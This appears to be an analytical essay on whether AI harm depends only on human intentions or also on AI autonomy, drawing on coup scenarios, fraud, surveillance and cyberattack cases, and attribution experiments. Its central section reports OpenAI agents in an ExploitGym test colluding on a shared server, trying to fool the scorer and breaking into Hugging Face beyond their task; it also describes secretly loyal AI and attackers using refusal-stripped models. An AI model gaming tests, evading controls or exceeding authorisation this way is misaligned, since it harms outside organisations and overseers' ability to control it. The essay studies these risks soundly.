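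They illustrate the danger with an invented story set in 2030. Nathan Reeves takes charge of the American government's AI project and gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next. The military deploys the systems without detecting the loyalty, and when the president tries to escalate a conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

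This is the best available argument that human misuse of AI could have permanent effects. If AI can replace everyone whose cooperation a ruler needs, the ordinary ways in which tyrannies end become much less reliable. But the argument gives weaker support than it seems to for the claim that AI can cause serious harm without autonomy. Reeves supplies the purpose and a few orders, while AI systems do the research, hide their loyalty to him from testers and control the robots. He couldn't supervise all this himself, and if he used thousands of people to do it, any of them could expose him. So even if the systems really are loyal and have no aims of their own, they need a great deal of autonomy to carry out his.

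For the same reason, a coup by a human could turn into a takeover by AI. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the leader would have to trust the AI, because most people would oppose the plan and so couldn't be used to control it. A system with hidden aims would have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. It might even leave the leader in office for a while to deal with other countries, which would make it hard to tell whether a human or an AI had taken over.

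The argument about coups also depends on how widely capable AI spreads. The essayist worries that anyone will be able to copy it, while Davidson and his co-authors worry that only a few people will have the best systems. If many people have similar systems, more of them can carry out attacks, but it is harder for one group to overpower everyone else. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is optimistic partly because he expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block attacks, much as a spam filter blocks spam.

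### Who thinks the danger lies in people

LeCun's argument appears in *Why They Disagree*, a study of how people reason about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews published between April 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and engineers. They used language models to identify each speaker's conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. Two people then reviewed the results, and neither had reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

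The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk and grouped the reasoning behind them. Eight speakers argued that the risk comes from human misuse rather than autonomous AI. They described AI systems as tools that people direct, with no will of their own, and attributed the harm to human decisions that AI makes possible or amplifies, such as decisions to manipulate people, watch them or build weapons.

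The study classed these eight as optimists about existential risk. Other speakers had similar worries about people but reached much darker conclusions. Seven thought that a few organisations or states could use AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently, and three thought that AI could help malevolent people cause a catastrophe. People who agree that humans are the danger can therefore disagree about how great it is, and their view may depend on whether they trust laws and institutions to restrain people.

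Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that an obedient AI may be more dangerous than a rebellious one. Its main concern is that people are bad at saying what they want. Its examples include trading algorithms that helped cause a sudden market crash while optimizing for speed and profit. The people who set such goals don't intend the damage, so these examples support the idea that AI needn't rebel to be dangerous, but they count against the intentions-only claim.

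The most common argument on the other side, given by 12 of the podcast's speakers, is about misaligned superintelligence. They expect AI systems to become vastly more capable than people and to pursue goals that don't include human welfare. They argue that such a system would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goal, and that it would push humanity aside or destroy it because most possible goals leave no place for humans. On this view, even a well-meaning operator is dangerous, because they may fail to give the system the goals they intended.

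The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another of the podcast's guests, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. People can learn from most software failures and try again, but not from one that causes extinction. The Convergence essay likewise holds that AI systems with their own misaligned goals present the clearest cases of existential catastrophe, and perhaps the hardest to avoid.

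The two sides share some concerns. Koçak and her colleagues say they disagree about whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or adds to it. More generally, the researchers found that opposing speakers on existential risk differed mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and only occasionally about values. The split of eight speakers against 12 is weak evidence of which side is right, or even of which view is more common among experts, because the podcast's host chose the guests. All the interviews took place before OpenAI's agents did something nobody had directed them to do.

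### Why autonomy can still matter

The argument gives good reason to think that a human purpose can replace an AI's own aims, but it does not show that those aims, or the AI's autonomy in carrying out a task, make no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that human misuse had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and misaligned AI, independently, had another 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Someone who dismissed either danger because the other could cause a catastrophe on its own would overlook almost half of that risk.

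The two dangers are probably related, and autonomy can affect both. Suppose two leaders want to seize a country and have equally capable AI. One leader's systems stop for a human decision at every important step, so that leader needs thousands of willing supervisors. The other's systems can run the police, the army and the economy with hardly any supervision. Their intentions are the same, but the second leader is much more likely to succeed and much harder to remove. If Davidson and his co-authors are right about why people's cooperation matters, their argument is evidence against the intentions-only claim.

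Intentions may also depend on what AI can do. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. In their story, Reeves didn't start out planning a coup, and his AI adviser proposed the secret loyalties.

Autonomy could even reduce the danger in one respect. Soldiers and officials restrain a ruler because they have their own aims and consciences, whereas a perfectly obedient machine would do whatever the ruler ordered. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* therefore suggests giving AI systems some idea of their proper purpose, so that they resist anyone who tries to turn them to another. Such systems might also resist people trying to correct them, and another participant objects that if their values turned out to be bad, people might be unable to change them.

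## What has happened when people directed AI to do harm

We need real cases to see how much harm people have done with AI and how much of the work they still had to do themselves. Hypothetical examples, such as an imagined dictator or a paperclip-making machine, can only help us check whether an argument is consistent.

### Frauds that needed very little autonomy

The payment frauds that Manhattan prosecutors described in November 2026 allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026. ABC News lists the losses of six victims, including hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida. Together the six lost about $32 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the others lost similar amounts, the total of more than $129 million would come from about two dozen victims.

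AI only imitated people in these frauds, so it is hard to say how much of the loss to blame on it. Researchers call the difference AI makes to what a person can do "uplift". Criminals were impersonating chief executives by phone and email long before they could clone voices, and one of the three accused has a 2008 conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Perhaps they would have stolen much of the money without AI. If the charges are true, these people did $129 million of harm with AI, and the uplift is some unknown part of that.

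It is easier to see how much AI helped in an earlier fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. According to press reports at the time, the employee suspected a scam until they joined a video call on which every other participant was an AI-generated fake that looked and sounded like a colleague. The employee then sent the criminals about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million, in 15 transfers. The message alone hadn't convinced the employee, so the fraud probably depended on the fake video, but people still planned it and collected the money.

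Both cases support the not-needed claim, because neither required software that could make a plan or take a step by itself.

### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on recent abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a surveillance platform called Lakana 360, built for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic believes that a single customer, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude in place of a team of engineers to do most of the engineering.

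The platform covers Mali's three mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption and try to infer secret meetings. An intelligence officer can also enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, but the consultant asked for the dossier feature to work without one.

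We can't quantify this harm as we can a fraud. Anyone in Mali with a phone may have lost some privacy and legal protection, and a few may have lost much more. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society groups. Anthropic doesn't link any particular arrest to Lakana 360, so although we know the platform's capabilities, we don't know how the intelligence service has used them.

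The consultant decided what the platform was for. Claude may well have written long stretches of the code without supervision, but the platform would be just as intrusive if the consultant had approved every line. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work but did not affect the finished product. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the government ran the platform locally with other models.

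In another of Anthropic's cases, two units linked to Iranian security agencies used Claude to build surveillance tools. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of their requests for software. This kind of work is hard for a model to refuse consistently because, for example, a program that matches phone numbers with names looks much the same whether it is for a phone company or a secret police force.

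### How many attacks people have reported

Single cases can't show how common misuse is. In *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler tried to count cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, including impersonation fraud. He wanted to know how much attackers use AI and which tools they use, as he explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). By 17 November 2026 the dataset contained 289 attacks reported since January 2023. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25.

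The last two groups together make up the cases in which AI did attack work, and all of these date from 2025 or 2026.

| | Reported attacks | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work | Share in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| **2024** | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| **2025** | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| **2026, to 17 November** | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

Miessler grades each case by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. He counts 146 as confirmed, meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that attackers used AI and has evidence, such as the provider's own records. Another 110 are strong, meaning that a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the attackers' code. The remaining 33 are suspected, meaning that the evidence is weak, or comes from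 a single secondary source or the attackers' own boasts. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

The grades don't measure damage. For example, one confirmed case from 2024 is an attempt to imitate the voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password manager company. The dataset includes attempts like this alongside the Arup fraud, so the number of attacks it lists doesn't show how many caused harm.

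Miessler warns that his figures cover only the attacks people noticed and wrote up. A single publication can change them a lot. All five entries for February 2024, almost a fifth of that year's total, concern hacking groups that used ChatGPT. An attack that AI ran by itself is also more likely to be reported than one in which a criminal asked a chatbot to improve an email, which leaves few traces for the victim to find. So 45% is probably too high as an estimate of how often AI does attack work when criminals use it. The figures are biased in the other direction too, because a company can watch attackers who use its own service but not those who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

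It is also unclear whether the dataset includes attacks that nobody ordered. It is described as covering attacks "where attackers used AI", which implies that somebody wanted to attack, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't obviously fit. The 25 attacks that AI ran on its own therefore can't be counted as cases of AI choosing to attack. An attack like the one Google found in November belongs in this group because AI carried it out on its own, even though somebody built the system to break into websites.

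Even with these biases, the change since 2024 is probably real. More people are looking for such attacks now, but an attack carried out by AI would have been big news in 2024, and the dataset doesn't contain one from that year. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, and it described the operation two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). By September 2026 the company was finding the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

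A separate Anthropic analysis of people who used AI for cyber operations supports this. The share rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second, in under a year. Anthropic assigned these ratings itself, giving the most weight to activities such as stealing credentials and moving through a victim's network.

### Attacks that agents mostly carried out

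Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations in its September report. People chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

One of these operations was run by a single person, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) who used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The attacks lasted a month and relied entirely on AI accounts stolen from other customers. One system managed several agents, which looked for weaknesses and checked one another's findings. The hacktivist broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including information about people's political opinions. They also collected data on the browsers of thousands of visitors to a news organisation's site.

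Criminals with more ordinary motives have done greater damage. Anthropic found several whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. In about 34 hours, the same attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all the work. In other attacks, members of the group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and got into airline systems that held the records of tens of millions of passengers. The operators typically gave the agents a general goal and often didn't understand the networks they were breaking into.

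Anthropic thinks that even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled people. This is an expert judgement, since nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it sees use of its own models most clearly. The cases are therefore much better evidence of what a few people can now achieve than of what a typical attacker does.

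*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes how one person based in Taiwan ran 12 agents with different but overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the system, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, where the operator obtained medical and personal data. It found no clear purpose beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, presumably for money.

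Attackers can build such systems from existing programs. Miessler also keeps an index of 154 freely available programs that let AI agents carry out hacking tasks. Security researchers sell and share such programs to test defences, but he has found 26 groups using 14 of them in real attacks. Seven of the programs are linked to confirmed breaches.

### The same intention with more autonomy

These people all meant to do harm, or at least knowingly accepted it. To find out whether autonomy made the harm worse, we need to keep the intention the same and change only how much the AI does without asking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the risk in a way that makes this easier. They estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four things:

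expected damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten attackers each launch 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Now suppose the same ten people, with the same goals, let agents do more of the work, so that each person can launch 1,000 attacks. The agents may succeed less often than a person who gives each target their full attention, so the table shows several possible success rates.

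| Attacks per attacker | Chance of success | Successes among all ten | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.4% | 128 | $102 million |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 640 | $512 million |
| 1,000 | 2% | 200 | $160 million |
| 1,000 | 1.28% | 128 | $102 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 | $80 million |

Careful human attacks succeed 6.4% of the time, while the agents' attacks succeed only 2% of the time. The agents still do over 50% more damage because they make five times as many attacks. Using agents increases the damage only if their success rate stays above 1.28%, a fifth of the human rate.

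If real attackers resemble those in the second or third row, the claim that only intentions matter is false, because the damage changes even though the intentions stay the same. But these figures are only illustrative, so we need evidence that autonomy lets one person attack more often.

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found one approach that worked and used AI to repeat it against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted around 50 organisations, and some of its AI agents kept working while their owners were away. Neither case has a control group for comparison.

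According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts and now consists of a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This case comes closer to a controlled comparison because the unit's purpose stayed the same while the number of people needed to carry it out fell sharply. Anthropic doesn't report how many investigations the old teams produced, so we can't calculate how much more each person now does. Some of the gain came from work that requires little autonomy, such as translating documents and filling in standard forms.

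Autonomy can also affect the other three factors. People without the skill to attack by hand may try if agents will do it for them, which adds to the number of attackers. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage operation used agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious software and to rebuild the software until the products couldn't, which would help keep the success rate up. Agents that can copy data from dozens of organisations in a day and a half may also increase the damage from each success, because they take more before anybody reacts. Still, autonomy in execution most directly affects the number of attacks one person can run, because it reduces the time that person spends on each.

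Murray and colleagues studied AI's total effect in nine scenarios, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. They first used past cases and threat reports to estimate the risk with little or no AI. They then estimated how each factor in that risk would change if attackers had AI that reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts made these second estimates for one scenario, and the researchers tried using language models in place of experts to make estimates on a larger scale. They combined the estimates by simulation.

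The results suggested that the best AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI seemed to help with both the quantity and the quality of attacks. The study covered everything AI can contribute, including better-written messages, which need no autonomy, so these results may not be evidence against giving the number of attacks special importance.

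The authors advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the disagreements among their experts suggest why. The experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage than for the chances of success. The factor that autonomy affects most directly is therefore among the hardest for experts to estimate. The language models' estimates of the increases in these quantities were usually smaller than the human experts' estimates.

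The payment frauds reached a similar total in a different way. At $5.3 million per victim, it would take only about 24 successes to reach prosecutors' $129 million, compared with 128 in the first row of the table. A few people who choose rich victims and persuade them patiently can do as much damage as a larger group making many cheap attacks. More autonomy would increase the harm from many kinds of crime, but a crime can cost victims more than $100 million without it.

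### When the operator runs out of time

Agents can launch attacks while their operator sleeps, but a successful attack usually makes more work for the operator, because somebody has to find out what the agents stole, negotiate with the victim and move the money.

Suppose each of the ten attackers works 2,000 hours a year and spends 50 hours on every success. In the first row of the table, each has about 13 successes, which take 640 hours and leave almost seven hours for each of their 200 attacks. In the $160 million row, each has 20 successes, which take 1,000 hours and leave only one hour for each of their 1,000 attacks. At that pace, agents would have to do most of what the attacker used to do by hand.

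If agents then learned to launch attacks with no human help, each attacker could launch as many as they could pay for, but each would still have time for only 40 successes a year. At $0.8 million per success, ten attackers could do at most $320 million of damage a year (10 × 40 × $0.8 million). The human overseer's time limits Gwern's trading firm in the same way.

The limit isn't fixed. Attackers can recruit people they trust, look for richer victims, or give the agents some of the work that comes after a break-in. The Russian espionage operation already used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A spy may still need to read a minister's email, or at least a summary of it, but doesn't need to spend days sorting it first.

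The operator in Taiwan ran into this limit. According to Acronis, the 12 agents at times produced more data than one person could handle, and some of it was wrong. The operator had told the agents not to interrupt. This saved the operator's attention, but it also meant the agents made decisions the operator might not have made, such as passing over a Honduran military base because they classed it as outside their task.

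Some of these problems came from using weak models. The commercial models the operator tried would help build the system, but they repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or break in, and some asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator had to use local models that had been modified not to refuse, which were less capable and ran with too little computing power. An attacker with a better model that also didn't refuse would spend less time correcting mistakes, so this case shows that human attention can limit an operation, but not how much it will limit future ones.

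The Chinese-speaking group with the two undergraduates also seems to have been selective with its time. Its automated systems targeted organisations around the world, but Anthropic found that its members concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The members may have been short of time, or they may have been more interested in those victims.

Frauds that depend on conversation are the most limited in scale, because people have to hold the conversations. According to prosecutors, somebody in the American case had to keep each employee convinced through several calls. If AI could hold these conversations by itself, the same three people could run many more of them. Anthropic found an early version of this in a political operation linked to an Iranian opposition group. Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's posts to copy his style, and the operators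 then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an account that used AI.

### How serious the recorded harm is

These cases easily reach the lowest of the three levels of serious harm. The attacks by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates qualify because of how many people's data they took, and Lakana 360 could affect most of a country.

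Investigators have not traced a death to the AI in any of these cases, but some come close enough to cause concern. The operator in Taiwan broke into emergency services providers. Shutting down their systems could have delayed ambulances, but the confirmed harm was data theft. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't report that they tried.

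Surveillance could also lead to deaths that never appear in records like these. If an intelligence service uses a dossier to find a dissident who then disappears, outsiders may never learn about the dossier. The lack of recorded deaths is therefore better evidence about fraud and data theft, whose victims tend to report what happened, than about government surveillance.

The record may also understate what is now possible. In every cyberattack and surveillance case Anthropic found, people used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. It found no such misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards. We don't know what the same people would have done with stronger models and no safeguards.

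The evidence about lasting loss of political freedom is mixed. The governments in these surveillance cases were repressing people before they had AI, and nothing shows that AI has made their rule permanent. But Mali is a small, real example of what Davidson and his co-authors fear, which is that rulers will no longer need people who might refuse to help them. A national surveillance platform would normally require a team of engineers, any of whom could have objected to leaving out the court order or told a journalist. In Mali, one willing consultant had a model do the work. The intelligence service still needs officers to follow and arrest people, and those officers can refuse.

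## Harm that no operator intended

AI agents can do damage that nobody ordered, so even an operator who means no harm has reason to worry. The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case, because OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all investigated it.

### How a test became an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. According to Greenblatt, the instructions made clear that the agent could use only that flaw and would fail if it got the flag any other way.

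Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't offer a way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators hadn't intended this and estimate that it affects 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal server and found that they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held back from relying on this method because they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained flags.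 OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, but hundreds of them spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

Hugging Face became involved because it hosts data about tests like ExploitGym. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them with other agents. The next day agents got into the company's live systems, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports roughly 17,600 separate actions in total. The agents had also used four accounts on other public services. *OpenAI Models Hack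 Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, so the lasting damage seems to have been limited.

### What the agents were after

The investigators looked for motives in the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. They used a language model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and solutions or records for around 30. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to pass the test.

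Many agents noted that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent stayed out of the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

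Most of the break-in looks like an attempt by the agents to pass their tasks, so it needn't show that they had adopted aims of their own. However, 21 of the 100 agents also cited helping the others as a reason. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, but nobody had asked it to do so here. These agents therefore seem to have had at least a little autonomy in their aims.

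The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about what they did. The records were far too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. They found that it made mistakes and uncritically adopted the agents' viewpoint, and they didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully. But OpenAI also concluded in its own reconstruction that its agents broke in without being told to.

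### Other break-ins that nobody ordered

OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts in May. OpenAI found that agents in unrelated research had created a repository on the site using login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. One agent then set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* adds that this happened in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, and that four of the six affected the same organisation. Even at that low rate, a company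 that runs so many tests should expect some failures.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to defeat the controls that kept them offline. The task given to Anthropic's models was to break into a practice target, and nobody meant them to break into a real one.

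Meta has confirmed a similar breach by one of its models, also after a misconfiguration. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

### The reply that people were careless

Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* points out that in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, no model decided by itself to attack random targets. Researchers gave the models tools, internet access or vulnerable systems to see how well they could hack. Someone who thinks that only intentions matter could argue from this that the agents were just the means by which people's bad decisions did harm. OpenAI's staff set the goal, switched off safeguards, included impossible tasks and let some agents run for days.

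OpenAI's account provides plenty of support for this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software server. It took the server offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents began exploiting a different flaw in the same software. OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for getting round the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on.

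Human carelessness contributed a lot to the break-in. But negligent people don't intend the harm they cause, so a defender who explains the break-in this way has given up the intentions-only claim.

The defender could instead argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead anyway, which would make this human-directed misuse. Its staff did know that agents had broken through internal controls. But OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board, and neither investigation found that anyone expected an attack on another company. The evidence about what staff knew comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, and a court might reach a different conclusion.

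A better claim would be that the harm AI does depends on what operators intend and how careful they are. But how much care they need to take depends on what the system might do unsupervised. Leaving a spell-checker running all weekend, for example, isn't careless. OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to start probing its surroundings and join the message board. This is partly because long runs offer more opportunities to do so, but that is one way autonomy in execution makes a system more dangerous, even though the staff intended no more harm by a long run than by a short one.

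### Whether technology is neutral

The intentions-only claim resembles an older idea, that technology is neutral and only the people who use it are good or bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a careful version of this idea in a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns don't kill, people kill". He argues that artefacts can't contain values, because valuing something means preferring it and being moved to act by that preference. In his view, a bridge has no preferences and contains only building materials, so the values belong to the people who planned, built and use it.

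The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technology is not neutral. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island. He says the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep buses, and therefore many poor and black people, away from the beaches. Other scholars have disputed this story, and it describes intended harm. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is a better test of whether technology can cause harm that nobody intended.

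Researchers at the University of California developed the tomato harvester, which cost more than $50,000 and made sense only for large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The machine favoured large growers over small growers and farmworkers, whatever its inventors wanted.

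We can apply both views to an experiment that OpenAI ran after the break-in. It measured how often models taking the ExploitGym test attacked systems outside their assigned task under two arrangements. One used brief, general instructions like those OpenAI gives its research models. The other used the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its commercial coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, the Codex arrangement could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. An operator could choose either arrangement while intending the model to solve the task without attacking anyone else.

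Pitt could accept this result. He would say that neither arrangement has values and that the improvement came from people who cared about safety and wrote better instructions. Winner would emphasise that the arrangement affects how much harm happens, even if everyone who uses it means well. These views are compatible because Pitt's thesis is about where values are found, not what a tool is likely to do. A ladder with a loose rung doesn't have bad values, but it is more dangerous than a sound ladder. Pitt could therefore be right even though the intentions-only claim is false.

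Defending that claim requires showing that people with the same intentions will do about as much harm with one tool as with another, and the experiment is evidence against this. A defender could reply, with some justification, that the Codex instructions simply told the model more clearly what its operators wanted, but the original instructions had already told the agents to use only the specified flaw. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because it changed the model's guidance and not how long it could run without supervision.

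### Whom people call the cause

Philosophers' arguments about neutrality may not match how other people assign responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on this question with participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. Carro and Lagnado recruited 50 people for the first and about 160 for each of the others. Everyone read an invented story in which somebody hacks bank accounts and the account holders lose money, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how far it caused the loss and how much it was to blame.

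In the first experiment, participants read a story in which a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to do so by hacking. They rated how much each had caused the loss, giving the system an average of 80 and the user 42. The second experiment compared this story with two others.

| Who decided what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The user chose both the goal and the hacking** | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
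| **The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking** | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| **The AI chose both** | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants cared a great deal about who decided to hack, but when the AI had made that decision, they cared little about whether it had also chosen the goal. This could mean that people hold a system more responsible when it has more freedom over how to carry out a task. But only the user in the first row wanted a crime, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's freedom from the effect of the user's intentions.

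Participants also judged humans and machines differently for doing the same thing. In the third experiment, the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Even when the AI told the person to hack, participants rated the person as more of a cause than the AI, by 83 to 57. The gap was much larger when the AI asked only for money and the person decided to hack.

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system despite learning in tests that it could attack banks. Participants rated the user and the developer about equally as causes. They blamed the user more but thought the developer was better able to foresee the loss. In the other version, the user asked only for money and left the system unsupervised, and the developer had never run the tests. Participants rated the developer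 and the AI about equally as causes. They judged the developer similarly whether it had ignored the test results or never run the tests. Adding the developer made people hold the user less responsible, especially when the user had asked only for money, but it had little effect on how they judged the AI.

The version with the untested system is closest to the Hugging Face case, although there OpenAI was both the developer and the user. If people judged the real event the same way, they would probably regard both OpenAI and its agents as causes. That judgment fits the view that developers are responsible for what their systems do, but not the view that only intentions matter, because neither the developer nor the user in the story wanted anybody to hack a bank.

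The exact ratings seem to depend partly on how the story describes the AI. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, even though the user's actions were the same. Judgements this sensitive to wording are some evidence of how a jury might react, but little evidence of what would prevent another break-in.

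### Six ways that AI does harm

Records of actual harm are better evidence on that point. From the incidents she studied, Hoffmann identified six mechanisms by which AI causes harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database. Three involve somebody who intends harm:

- harm by design, in which the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people
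- misuse, in which a user does harm with a system that its developer meant for something else, such as hackers using ChatGPT for phishing
- attacks on AI systems, in which somebody interferes with a system, for example by tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards

In the other three, the harm is unintended:

- AI failures, in which the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results
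- failures of human oversight, as when reviewers accepted the voice-recognition results in the British visa case
- integration harm, in which a system works as designed but does damage in its setting, as when Amazon's search engine ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones

AI failures are the most prominent mechanism of harm in the database. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI causes harm only when someone intends it, especially as Hoffmann thinks press coverage may make misuse look more common than it is. But when she couldn't tell whether a harm was intended, she assumed it wasn't, so some intended harms may be recorded as unintended.

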